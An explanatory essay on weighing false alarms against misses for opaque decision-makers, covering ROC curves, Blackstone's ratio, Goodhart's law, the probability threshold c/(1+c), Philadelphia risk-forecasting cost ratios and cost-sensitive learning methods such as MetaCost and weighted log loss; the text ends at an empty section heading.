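# Steering an opaque decision-maker with a cost function, and what goes wrong when its error ratio becomes the target

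## False alarms, misses and decision-makers that cannot be inspected

Many decisions involve sorting cases into two groups. A criminal court convicts or acquits, a benefits office investigates a claim or pays it, and a spam filter blocks a message or lets it through. The decision-maker has incomplete evidence, so it will sometimes make one of two errors. A **false positive** is acting against a case that did not warrant it, such as convicting an innocent person or flagging an honest claim. A **false negative** is failing to act on a case that did warrant it, such as acquitting a guilty person or missing a fraud. Engineers call these errors false alarms and misses.

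With the evidence held fixed, a decision-maker that demands more proof before acting will make fewer false positives and more false negatives. Somebody therefore has to judge how much worse one error is than the other, and lawyers have put numbers on that judgement since at least the twelfth century. A cost function turns the number into a rule by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. This is attractive because an overseer can state the penalties without understanding how the decision-maker reasons. However, nobody can see from outside whether the decision-maker has adopted the penalties. Anybody can count at least some of the errors, so it is tempting to control the count instead.

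### A benefits office with three settings

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent and 800 are honest. The **base rate**, meaning the share of cases that truly warrant action, is 20%. The office estimates the probability that each claim is fraudulent and flags the claim if the estimate is above a **threshold**. The threshold is low at setting A, where slight suspicion is enough, higher at setting B, and highest at setting C, where the office wants strong evidence.

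| Setting | False negatives (frauds missed) | False positives (honest claims flagged) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 160 | 90% | 20% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 70% | 5% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 50% | 1.25% |

The **detection rate** is the share of warranted cases that the decision-maker acts on. At setting A, the office catches 180 of the 200 frauds. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of unwarranted cases that it acts on, which at setting A is 160 of the 800 honest claims, or 20%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged claims that are honest, which is 47% (160 of 340).

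If false alarms and misses were equally bad, B would be the best of the three, with 100 errors compared with 180 for A and 110 for C. But C flags 30 fewer honest claimants than B and misses 40 more frauds, and the table alone is not enough to decide whether that is a good exchange.

We can plot the three settings on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. C is very close to the left edge, halfway up. B is slightly to its right and higher, and A is further right and near the top. An office that flagged nothing would be at the bottom left corner, and one that flagged everything would be at the top right. The line through these points is the **ROC curve** (for "receiver operating characteristic"). It shows the pairs of detection rate and false-alarm rate that a decision-maker can reach by changing its threshold.

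The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Going from C to B, the office catches 40 more frauds and flags 30 more honest claims. Going from B to A, it catches another 40 frauds but flags 120 more honest claims. We should expect this shape if the office's estimates are any good, because it flags the most suspicious claims first, and a growing share are honest as it moves on to less suspicious ones. If the office flagged claims at random, its points would lie on the straight diagonal, since flagging 20% of claims would catch about 20% of the frauds.

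A new threshold only moves the office along the curve, which changes the mix of errors. The office needs better evidence, or a better reading of it, to move the whole curve towards the top left corner and catch more fraud at the same false-alarm rate.

### What an outsider can see and change

The table depends on someone knowing which 200 claims are fraudulent and being able to set the threshold directly. Neither condition generally holds for an **opaque decision-maker**, meaning a person, institution or model whose decisions can be observed but whose reasoning cannot be inspected.

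A jury hears the evidence in open court, deliberates in private and returns a verdict without giving reasons. Its threshold for conviction is proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody outside the jury room knows what probability the jurors attach to that phrase. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that courts avoid defining the standard, and that one of two defendants facing identical facts may go free only because the fact-finders in the two cases understood the phrase differently. Their claim that this affects the outcome of every criminal trial seems too strong, since any sensible reading of the phrase leads to the same verdict when the evidence is overwhelming. In close cases, though, their complaint is hard to answer. It is also hard to test, because a court cannot try the same defendant before two real juries and compare the verdicts.

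A trained model is opaque for a different reason. Its developer can print out every parameter, but the resulting list of numbers does not explain why the model flagged Mrs Smith's claim. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) adopts a textbook description of how engineers train a neural network, in which they search for parameters $\theta$ that significantly reduce a cost function $J(\theta)$. This function typically includes a measure of performance on the training examples.

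Thomas and Uminsky retell a medical case that shows how much a model's real basis for deciding can differ from the apparent one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined which entries in patients' electronic records best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The data recorded a stroke only when someone had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for one, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. Someone who saw only the predictions, and checked them only against the same billing codes, could easily have concluded that the model was good at predicting strokes.

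An outsider can still usually see the cases going in and the decisions coming out, and some of the errors surface later, as when an appeal succeeds or an investigation finds nothing. If the decision-maker is a model, the outsider may also be able to experiment by resubmitting a claim with one detail changed.

Juries and models also differ in how they can be steered. A judge can reword the jury's instructions or exclude evidence, but cannot set the jurors' threshold. A model's developer chooses its cost function, and Thomas and Uminsky list how to weigh false positives against false negatives as one of the choices this involves. If the model gives a score rather than a yes or no, its user can also choose the threshold.

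### Ten guilty persons

The best-known attempt to weigh the two errors comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in the 1760s, "It is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer." Lawyers call this ten-to-one figure **Blackstone's ratio**.

*n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-joking but thoroughly footnoted survey, collects many alternatives to ten. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish legal theorist, thought it better to acquit 1,000 guilty persons than to put one innocent person to death. He argued that once judges may execute on anything short of certainty, they will accept a little less proof each time, until they convict at their own caprice. Volokh notes that this argument is equally consistent with an infinite number. Two English judges gave lower numbers, also for execution. John Fortescue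 gave 20 in 1471, and Matthew Hale gave 5 in the seventeenth century. Hale had particular cases in mind, including two in which the supposed murder victim turned up alive after the supposed murderer had been hanged. He admitted that the doctrine had drawbacks, since direct evidence of witchcraft was hard to find and he believed that many witches escaped as a result.

Blackstone's figure is twice Hale's, and it covers any innocent person who "suffers", whereas Hale, Fortescue and Maimonides were all writing about death. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, Epps (2015) traces the maxim's prominence largely to the fact that death was once the only penalty for many crimes, and finds in that history no compelling reason to keep it now. Even if we keep the principle, a ratio chosen for executions does not carry over unchanged to suspending a benefit payment.

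American judges have not agreed on a number either. In Volokh's tally of state courts, the figure is 1 in Florida, 10 in Georgia, 99 in New Mexico and 100 in Oklahoma, while 21 states had never ruled on the matter. The US Supreme Court cited Fortescue, Hale and Blackstone in 1895 but declined to choose between them. In 1970 Justice Harlan called convicting the innocent "far worse" than freeing the guilty but gave no ratio. A ratio of ten first appeared in a majority opinion in 1978, as "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption". In 1992 a federal appeals court considering whether to confine people for mental illness thought that ten might be too high for that decision and that the right figure was perhaps three or five.

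Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the larger numbers came from writers competing for applause, each raising the last one's figure until some demanded absolute certainty, which would mean nobody could ever be punished. James Fitzjames Stephen, the Victorian jurist, compared the maxim to arming soldiers with bad guns so that they would miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bad gun may well hit friends too, which makes it more like a worse ROC curve than a higher threshold. Stephen's stronger objection was that everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing. Missing ten murderers is a different loss from missing ten shoplifters, but both count the same in a single ratio.

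The maxim is also ambiguous, though most people who quote it overlook this. It can be read as a claim about how bad the two errors are, or about how many of each there should be.

On the first reading Blackstone was giving a **cost ratio**, written $c$, which is a judgement of value:

$$c = \frac{\text{cost of one false positive}}{\text{cost of one false negative}}$$

Convicting one innocent person is then as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones, so $c = 10$. (Strictly, "better that" implies at least ten.) On the second reading the maxim describes an **error ratio**, written $r$, which is an outcome:

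$$r = \frac{\text{number of false negatives}}{\text{number of false positives}}$$

Here a properly run system acquits ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, so $r = 10$. Blackstone's figure gives ten for both ratios because false positives are in the numerator of the cost ratio and the denominator of the error ratio. The two are therefore easy to confuse, but a decision-maker that applies a cost ratio perfectly need not produce an error ratio of the same size.

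In the benefits office, $r$ is 20/160, or 0.125, at setting A, 1.5 at B, and 10 at C. An inspector who read Blackstone as talking about outcomes would immediately approve of C. One who read him as talking about costs would first have to use $c$ to work out how sure the office should be before it flags anyone, and then find the setting that comes closest.

Pi and colleagues mix the two readings in one sentence when they observe that courts that will not define the standard of proof happily endorse "precise numerical objectives" concerning the "relative undesirability" of errors. An objective is something to be achieved, like $r$, and undesirability is a cost, like $c$. Epps treats the maxim as shorthand for a looser idea than either reading, that minimising wrongful convictions matters more than overall accuracy. That idea needs no exact number, and it would be enough to prefer C to B, even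 though C makes 110 errors and B only 100.

### Goodhart's law

An overseer who wants an opaque decision-maker to respect a certain cost ratio cannot look inside it to check, so the obvious alternative is to check the error ratio, or the part of it that comes to light. The error ratio is then a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of what the overseer wants, as the billing code was used in place of the stroke. **Goodhart's law** is the tendency of such a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it as a target.

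The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. "Any observed statistical regularity", Goodhart wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." According to Thomas and Uminsky, central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had until then moved in a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship broke down after the quantity became a target. Goodhart does not seem to have considered the sentence a major contribution. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious academic articles.

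The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was drawing on Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), which had already stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

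Goodhart's own version is more useful here than the later ones because it draws attention to the regularity that is supposed to collapse. In the benefits office, the regularity is that $r$ rises as the office becomes more careful about whom it flags. An auditor who saw $r$ rise from 1.5 to 10 would infer that fewer honest claimants were under suspicion, and would be right if the office had changed only its threshold. If the auditor now makes the office's budget depend on reaching 10, the office has a reason to reach it by any available means, and the auditor can no longer safely infer from a rise in $r$ that fewer honest claimants are under suspicion.

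Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe this a little more formally. A regulator has a goal $G$, which assigns a value to every possible state of the system. The regulator cannot observe $G$, so it acts on a metric $M$. In the simplest case, it accepts any state in which $M$ is above a cut-off. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising this way destroys the statistical relationship between $M$ and $G$. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, ranging from ordinary noise in the metric to deliberate manipulation by someone with other aims.

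When a model is trained, the measure is the target from the start, because training works by reducing the cost function. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that AI increases the risks of optimising metrics. This does not show that any particular cost function will go wrong, and much depends on how closely it matches what its designers want. But Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy. A training run applies much more than an office manager who checks the error ratio once a quarter.

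## From a stated cost ratio to a decision rule

Suppose the head of the benefits office decides that flagging an honest claim is five times as bad as missing a fraud, so $c = 5$. A clerk has to decide whether to flag a claim that has an 80% chance of being fraudulent.

We can count one missed fraud as one unit of cost. If the clerk pays the claim, there is an 80% chance of losing one unit, so the expected cost is 0.8. If the clerk flags it, there is a 20% chance of losing five units, so the expected cost is 1. The clerk should pay, even though the claim is four times as likely to be fraudulent as honest.

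For a claim with probability $p$ of being fraudulent, paying has an expected cost of $p$ and flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$. Flagging is at least as good as paying when

$$(1-p)\,c \le p.$$

Adding $pc$ to both sides gives $c \le p(1+c)$, and therefore

$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.50 when $c = 1$, 0.83 when $c = 5$ and 0.91 when $c = 10$. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Binary choice with asymmetric loss*, interpret it as the fraction of the total error cost that is due to false positives. With $c = 5$, the two penalties add up to six units, and the false positive accounts for five of them. If a false negative is the worse error, $c$ is below 1 and the threshold is below 0.50. With $c = 0.1$, it is 1/11, or about 0.09.

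The rule works as intended only if the office's probabilities are **calibrated**, meaning that about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be fraudulent actually are. An overconfident office will flag claims that it should pay under its own cost ratio.

Legal scholars usually trace the rule to John Kaplan's 1968 article *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) restates it as a rule that a jury should convict if the probability of guilt times the "disutility" of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the disutility of convicting an innocent one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give Kaplan's threshold as $1/(1 + D_g/D_i)$, where $D_g$ is the disutility of acquitting the guilty and $D_i$ that of convicting the innocent. Since $D_g/D_i$ is $1/c$, this is the same threshold. In machine learning, the standard reference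 is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which derives the threshold from a table of costs for all four possible outcomes.

### When correct decisions have costs too

The derivation above assumed that correct decisions cost nothing, but an investigation costs money even when it uncovers a fraud. Let $C_{TP}$ be the cost of flagging a fraudulent claim, $C_{FP}$ of flagging an honest one, $C_{FN}$ of paying a fraudulent one and $C_{TN}$ of paying an honest one. Comparing the expected costs of flagging and paying, as before, gives

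$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{(C_{FP} - C_{TN}) + (C_{FN} - C_{TP})}.$$

Suppose an investigation costs £400, a fraud costs £1,000 if the office pays it, and an honest claimant under investigation suffers hardship which the office values at £2,600. Paying an honest claim costs nothing, because the office owes the money. Investigating an honest claimant therefore costs £3,000 in total, while catching a fraud saves only £600, because the office still has to pay for the investigation. The full formula gives a threshold of 3,000/3,600, or 0.83, which corresponds to $c = 5$. Comparing only the costs of the two errors, £3,000 and £1,000, would give $c = 3$ and a threshold of 0.75.

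The two-error version is therefore enough as long as $c$ compares the *extra* cost of each error over the correct decision on the same case. Costs the office would bear either way cancel. Elkan adds that each error must cost more than the corresponding correct decision. If flagging an honest claim were no worse than paying it, and missing a fraud still cost something, the office should flag every claim.

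Elkan also gives an example with real money in it. A bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card transaction, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate purchase. For a $1,000 purchase the threshold works out at 40/1,060, or about 4%. The bank should refuse the purchase even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate. (Smaller purchases have a higher threshold, because there is less to lose.)

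These tables are easy to get wrong, and Elkan uses a well-known set of German credit data as a warning. Its cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that the bank has the same cash after refusing a customer whether or not that customer would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same cost. This is correct as accounting but doesn't change the decision. Under the published table, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default is at least 1/6. The threshold is the same if we count a repaid loan as a gain of 1 and both refusals as 0, and keep the cost of a default at 5. The published table misleads only when someone uses it to compare total costs for groups with different numbers of good and bad customers, as Elkan's own illustration does.

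### The same rule on the ROC curve

The threshold applies to one claim at a time, but the head of the office has to choose among settings A, B and C. At $c = 5$, setting A costs 20 + 5 × 160 = 820 units, B costs 60 + 5 × 40 = 260, and C costs 100 + 5 × 10 = 150. Flagging nobody would miss all 200 frauds and cost 200 units. C is therefore the best choice, and A costs about four times as much as flagging nobody.

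To see why this agrees with the threshold of 0.83, we can sort the 1,000 claims by the strictest setting at which the office flags them.

| Claims | Frauds | Honest | Share fraudulent | Slope of ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at C | 100 | 10 | 91% | 40 |
| Added by moving from C to B | 40 | 30 | 57% | 5.3 |
| Added by moving from B to A | 40 | 120 | 25% | 1.3 |
| Not flagged at any setting | 20 | 640 | 3% | 0.125 |

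Only the first group has a share of frauds above 83%, so the office should flag only that group. At $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, the second group also qualifies, and B is best. C is the best setting for any $c$ between 1.33 and 10. At $c = 10$, C and flagging nobody both cost 200 units, so an inspector who read Blackstone's ten as a cost ratio would be indifferent between them.

The last column of the table gives the equivalent condition on the ROC curve. Let $b$ be the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The average cost per claim is

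$$b(1-D) + c\,(1-b)F.$$

If the office lowers its threshold a little, $D$ rises by $\Delta D$, which saves $b\,\Delta D$, and $F$ rises by $\Delta F$, which adds $c(1-b)\Delta F$. The change is worth making as long as

$$\frac{\Delta D}{\Delta F} > c \cdot \frac{1-b}{b}.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the curve. On a smooth ROC curve that flattens steadily, the best point is where the slope has fallen to the right-hand side. In the benefits office $(1-b)/b$ is 4, so at $c = 5$ the office should keep moving along the curve while the slope is above 20. The slope is 40 on the way to C and 5.3 from C to B, so the office should stop at C.

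The required slope depends on the base rate as well as the cost ratio. If only 5% of claims were fraudulent, the slope would have to be 5 × 19 = 95, and flagging nobody would be better than C. The probability threshold would still be 0.83, but a claim with the same suspicious evidence would be less likely to be fraudulent.

The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio of the evidence in a borderline case, meaning how much more often a harmful act produces that evidence than a benign one does. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, uses this ratio to measure the strength of evidence. At $c = 5$, the office needs evidence at least 20 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones.

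A jury that already suspects the defendant needs much less evidence to convict. Koppl was responding to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who proposed convicting "serial felons" on "clear and convincing" evidence because releasing them is likely to do more harm. Laudan put that standard at roughly 70%, which implies $c = 2.33$. If the defendant's record alone persuades the jury that guilt is 80% likely, the required likelihood ratio is 2.33 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.58. The jury would then convict on evidence that is more typical of an innocent defendant than of a guilty one.

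Koppl also points out that the police would have more reason to blame unsolved crimes on people with records. This problem affects the derivation as well as Laudan's proposal, because we have treated the stream of cases as fixed. Kaplow argues that when a legal rule also influences how people behave beforehand, the best rule depends on those effects, and the base rate may not be central to it.

### Where the number comes from

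If we read the traditional numbers as cost ratios, Hale's 5 gives a threshold of 83%, Blackstone's 10 gives 91%, Fortescue's 20 gives 95% and Maimonides' 1,000 gives 99.9%. Among the American states in Volokh's tally, New Mexico's 99 and Oklahoma's 100 both give 99%. Florida's 1 gives 50%, which is roughly the standard for an ordinary civil lawsuit. The Florida courts are unlikely to have meant this as the standard for a criminal conviction.

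At least one judge has converted a standard of proof into a ratio. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), which Pi and colleagues quote, Judge Weinstein took a standard of 95% to mean preferring that 20 guilty people go free rather than more than one innocent person be convicted, and a standard of 99% to mean 100. (The exact figures are 19 and 99.) The arithmetic gives a ratio of costs, but Weinstein treated it as a ratio of people, a confusion that Michael DeKay criticised in 1996. Courts do not give jurors these numbers. Pi and colleagues report that courts have uniformly rejected defence lawyers' requests to explain reasonable doubt to jurors with Blackstone's maxim, including a request in Indiana in 1887.

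The other main way to get a cost ratio is to ask the public, through surveys, or the officials who will use the decisions. The criminologist Richard Berk has repeatedly asked officials. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009), they came from Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, which wanted to know which of its roughly 50,000 clients would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The department planned to supervise those people more closely and give them more services.

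In several conversations, the officials said that missing a future murderer was very costly. Wrongly identifying someone as a future murderer did not trouble them much, because it mainly meant paying for extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. "When pushed to quantify" these costs, they generally agreed that a false negative was about ten times as costly as a false positive. This reverses Blackstone's ratio, giving $c = 0.1$ and a threshold of 9%. The officials could still have agreed with Blackstone, since extra supervision does much less harm than a wrongful conviction.

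Other forecasting projects have used quite different ratios:

| What the model forecasts | False-negative cost : false-positive cost | $c$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder or attempted murder, Philadelphia | 10 : 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Arrest for violence after release at arraignment | 8 : 1 | 0.125 | 11% |
| Serious offences, later Philadelphia model | 2.6 : 1 | 0.38 | 28% |

The 8-to-1 ratio comes from *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021), which calls the trade-off "policy-determined". In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), the officials responsible for arraignments provisionally gave all errors the same cost and left the final ratios for later.

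*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) reports that stakeholders usually agree on relative costs quickly, but acknowledges that different groups might well choose different ratios. Quick agreement is not very reassuring if everyone consulted has the same job. The Philadelphia officials knew that murders by people under supervision dominate public discussion of their department. Needless supervision orders attract no such attention, and the probationers who would have had to comply with them took no part in the conversations that Berk and colleagues describe.

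The later Philadelphia ratio largely reflected staffing limits. The department's leaders again began with 10 to 1, but the resulting model classified far more people as high risk than the department could supervise. They lowered the ratio over several rounds of model-building, and the US Office of Justice Programs gives the result as 2.6. Limited staffing is a good reason to flag fewer people, but it isn't evidence that the officials had changed their minds about how bad it is to miss a serious offender.

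People can also ask for a ratio and then not apply it. In *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), Seed, a statistician at King's College London, made this complaint about the murder forecasts. Berk and colleagues had judged the 10-to-1 target met because their model produced about 9.5 false positives for each false negative. Seed replied that the ratio should instead set a probability threshold of 9.09% for each individual. In the test sample, 147 of the 2,340 people the model flagged later faced charges. That is 6.3%, so the flagged group was on average below the threshold.

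If a false positive costs 1 and a missed murderer costs 10, the model's errors cost 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have cost 3,450 on the published counts (3,480 in Seed's letter). The model does as well as flagging nobody only if a missed murderer is at least about 15 times as costly as a false positive. Seed did not recommend flagging nobody and suspected that 10 to 1 was too low. That seems plausible, given that the officials half-expected the extra services to do some good. The 8-to-1 model does better by the same test, since about 15% of the people it flagged were later arrested for violence, above the 11% threshold that its ratio implies.

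### Can anyone justify a particular number?

An old objection is that this precision is spurious. *Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* (1981), a comment on the dispute between Kaplan and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, notes that some critics find such techniques more misleading than helpful, and even think mathematical precision is incompatible with crucial values of the legal system. The range of proposed numbers is also a reason for doubt. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, cite Richard Posner's argument that convicting an innocent person costs far more than society gains by convicting one more guilty person. This is a good reason to set $c$ well above 1 in criminal trials, but it does not help us choose between 5 and 50.

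Even people who are confident of their values may dislike the threshold that follows from them. Suppose a juror scores convicting a guilty person as 1, acquitting an innocent person as 0.9, acquitting a guilty person as 0.5 and convicting an innocent person as 0. Convicting the innocent is the worst outcome by a wide margin, yet the four-outcome formula gives a threshold of 0.9/1.4, or 64%. Most people would say that a 64% chance of guilt leaves plenty of reasonable doubt. The juror has to revise either the scores or the standard of proof, and can't use the formula to decide which.

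The usual reply is that nobody can avoid having a number. We can rearrange the threshold formula to recover the cost ratio from any threshold $t$:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A judge who convicts at 95% and acquits at anything less acts as if $c = 19$, even if the judge has never thought about it. Similarly, Elkan explains that standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy, which implies a threshold of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 1. In Philadelphia, Berk and colleagues tried an ordinary logistic regression with this default on 30,000 people, of whom 322 later faced charges. It flagged two people and was wrong about one of them. The default treated missing a murderer as no worse than supervising somebody needlessly, which none of the officials believed.

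I find this reply convincing against anyone who wants to keep a threshold and refuse to discuss costs.

The derivation does not show that any particular ratio is right. It assumes a steady threshold, which twelve jurors with different ideas of reasonable doubt do not have, and a decision-maker who is weighing costs at all. A juror may believe the state has no right to punish anyone on less than a 95% chance of guilt, whatever the consequences. That juror behaves like someone with $c = 19$ but does not think a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

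People who disagree about the cost ratio can sometimes agree on the decision. Setting C is best for the benefits office at both $c = 2$ and $c = 9$, and the Philadelphia officials had no misgivings about results at ratios anywhere from 7 to 1 to 12 to 1. The benefits office reaches the same decision at both ratios partly because it has only three settings. If it could choose any threshold, it would flag claims at 67% for $c = 2$ and at 90% for $c = 9$, so the choice of ratio would determine whether claims between those thresholds were flagged.

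## Applying the weights to a machine, after training or during it

The head of the benefits office can tell a clerk to flag a claim when it is at least 83% likely to be fraudulent. If a trained model makes the decisions, the office can use the cost ratio after training, by applying the threshold to the model's output, or during training, by having the weighting built into the model.

Many methods treat the model, or the procedure that trains it, as a black box. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an overview of the field, calls them "wrappers" because they convert a classifier that ignores costs into one that accounts for them. These methods need different kinds of access, and an outsider who sees only the decisions can use very few of them.

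### Moving the threshold

Suppose the office buys a model that scores each claim from 0 to 100, and the seller keeps its workings secret. A score of 83 may not mean an 83% chance of fraud, but the office can use past claims with known outcomes to work out what share were fraudulent at each score. If 83% of the claims scoring about 64 were fraudulent, the office should flag claims that score 64 or more. It could also skip the probabilities and choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost on the past claims at $c = 5$.

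Applying the weights after training requires only the scores and a set of past cases with known outcomes. The weights are also easy to change. If the office later adopts $c = 2$, it only has to look up the score that corresponds to 67%. With calibrated scores, the Philadelphia probation department could have matched its high-risk group to its staffing by raising the threshold, without rebuilding the model.

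### Changing the training cases

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, builds the cost ratio into a model by relabelling its training cases. It draws many random samples from those cases and trains a separate model on each. For each training case, it averages the models' predictions to estimate the probability of fraud. If the models output only yes or no, the estimate is the share of yes outputs. MetaCost then replaces each label with whichever decision has the lower expected cost and trains a final model on the relabelled cases.

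At $c = 5$, a claim that looks 70% likely to be fraudulent gets the label "pay", even if investigators proved it was fraudulent. An honest claim that looks 90% likely to be fraudulent gets the label "flag". The labels now record what the office should have done given the evidence it had, rather than what happened, and the final model learns to imitate those decisions.

A MetaCost user needs the training cases and must be able to rerun the training procedure, but doesn't need to know how the procedure works. According to the University of Waikato's *Metacost*, which documents the university's own version of the program, the results should be similar to keeping all the models from those runs, averaging them, and choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost each time. MetaCost instead gives the user a single model, which is faster and may be easier to interpret.

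Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe proposed in 2003 to change which cases the model is trained on, without changing their labels. Their method keeps each training case with a probability proportional to the cost of getting it wrong. In the benefits office at $c = 5$, it keeps all 800 honest claims and each fraud with a probability of one in five, which leaves about 40 frauds.

An ordinary learning method, which treats all errors as equal, will now apply the right cost ratio without being given it. When the office moves from setting C to setting B, it flags 70 more claims, of which 40 are fraudulent and 30 are honest. After sampling, about 8 of these frauds and all 30 honest claims remain. The share of frauds falls from 57% to 21%, so a model that flags claims with an estimated fraud probability above 50% will pay them. Among the claims that the office already flags at setting C,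 the share falls from 91% to 67%, so the model will still flag them.

Elkan had already proved a general rule for two classes. To make a learning method with threshold $p_0$ behave as if its threshold were $p^*$, we should multiply the number of honest cases by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \cdot \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

If $p_0$ is 0.5 and $p^*$ is 5/6, this equals 5. Keeping a fifth of the frauds has the same effect on the proportions.

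The drawback is that the office has thrown away 160 of its 200 frauds, though it can reduce the damage by training models on several such samples and averaging them. Copying each honest claim five times would avoid discarding anything. Drummond and Holte (2003), in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, tested both approaches with a popular program for building decision trees. They found that discarding cases worked better, and that copying often made little difference to performance when the costs changed. Elkan argued that rebalancing has little effect on standard decision-tree and Bayesian methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards.

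Zhou and Liu observed in 2006 that methods for making decision trees cost-sensitive usually do not carry over directly to neural networks. The simplest alternative is to put the weights into the network's cost function, so that an error on an honest claim adds five times as much to the total as an error on a fraudulent one.

These methods may all offer the same trade-offs. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared sampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs for one application, and found that they produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Someone with only the scores and a movable threshold could therefore have reached the same trade-offs as someone who controlled the training.

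### When only yes or no comes out

If a decision-maker has two settings with known error rates, an overseer who can't get its scores or retrain it can still reach error rates in between by choosing at random which setting handles each case.

Suppose the company offers the office only settings A and C. If the office sends a random 20% of claims to A and the rest to C, it will on average flag 40 honest claims (20% of 160 plus 80% of 10) and miss 84 frauds. Setting B also flags 40 honest claims but misses only 60 frauds. On the ROC graph, the mixture lies on the straight line between A and C, and B is above that line because the curve bulges upwards.

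Mixing can't reduce the expected cost below that of the better setting, because its cost is a weighted average of the two. At $c = 5$, setting A costs 820 units, C costs 150 and this mixture costs 284. Mixing is useful when another constraint rules out the better setting. For example, an office that worries more about missed frauds might set $c = 0.4$. Setting A then costs 84 units and C costs 104, but A flags 340 claims. If the investigators can handle only 225, the office can send half the claims to each setting, at a cost of 94.

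The drawback is that the office would be deliberately treating identical claims differently because of a coin toss.

| Method | What the overseer needs | If the cost ratio changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Scores, and past cases with known outcomes | Choose a new threshold |
| MetaCost | Training cases, and the ability to rerun training many times | Relabel the cases and retrain |
| Sampling in proportion to cost | Training cases, and the ability to rerun training | Draw a new sample and retrain |
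| Weights in the cost function | Training cases, and control of the cost function | Retrain |
| Random mixing | Two settings with known error rates | Change the odds of the coin toss |

### Proper scoring rules

Moving the threshold is easiest when the model's probabilities are already calibrated, which depends partly on the cost function used in training. A **proper scoring rule** penalises probability forecasts in such a way that reporting the true probability minimises the average penalty. Classifiers are usually trained with one such rule, the log loss. If the model reports a probability $p$ of fraud, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the claim is fraudulent and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is honest.

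For a claim that is 70% likely to be fraudulent, the expected log loss is lowest for a report of 70%, at 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a report of 50% and 0.76 for 90%. Some sensible-looking penalties are not lowest at the true probability. If we count a fraud as 1 and an honest claim as 0, and use the distance between the report and the outcome as the penalty, the expected penalty is 0.42 for a report of 70% and only 0.30 for a report of 100%, so training on it would produce exaggerated forecasts. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper.

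Cost weights make the log loss improper. Let $w_1$ be the weight on fraudulent claims and $w_0$ the weight on honest ones. For a claim whose true probability of fraud is $q$, the expected loss is

$$-w_1\, q \ln p - w_0\,(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives the report with the lowest expected loss:

$$p = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0 (1-q)}.$$

At $c = 5$ we can set $w_1 = 1$ and $w_0 = 5$. The model should then report 67% for a claim that is 91% likely to be fraudulent, and 21% for one that is 57% likely, the same figures as sampling produced. A clerk who flags every claim scored above 50% then unknowingly applies the 83% threshold.

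The distortion loses no information, because anyone who knows the weights can recover the true probability from the reported figure. If models learned perfectly, the office would get the same decisions whether it built the weights into training or applied them afterwards.

### An experiment with X-rays and photographs

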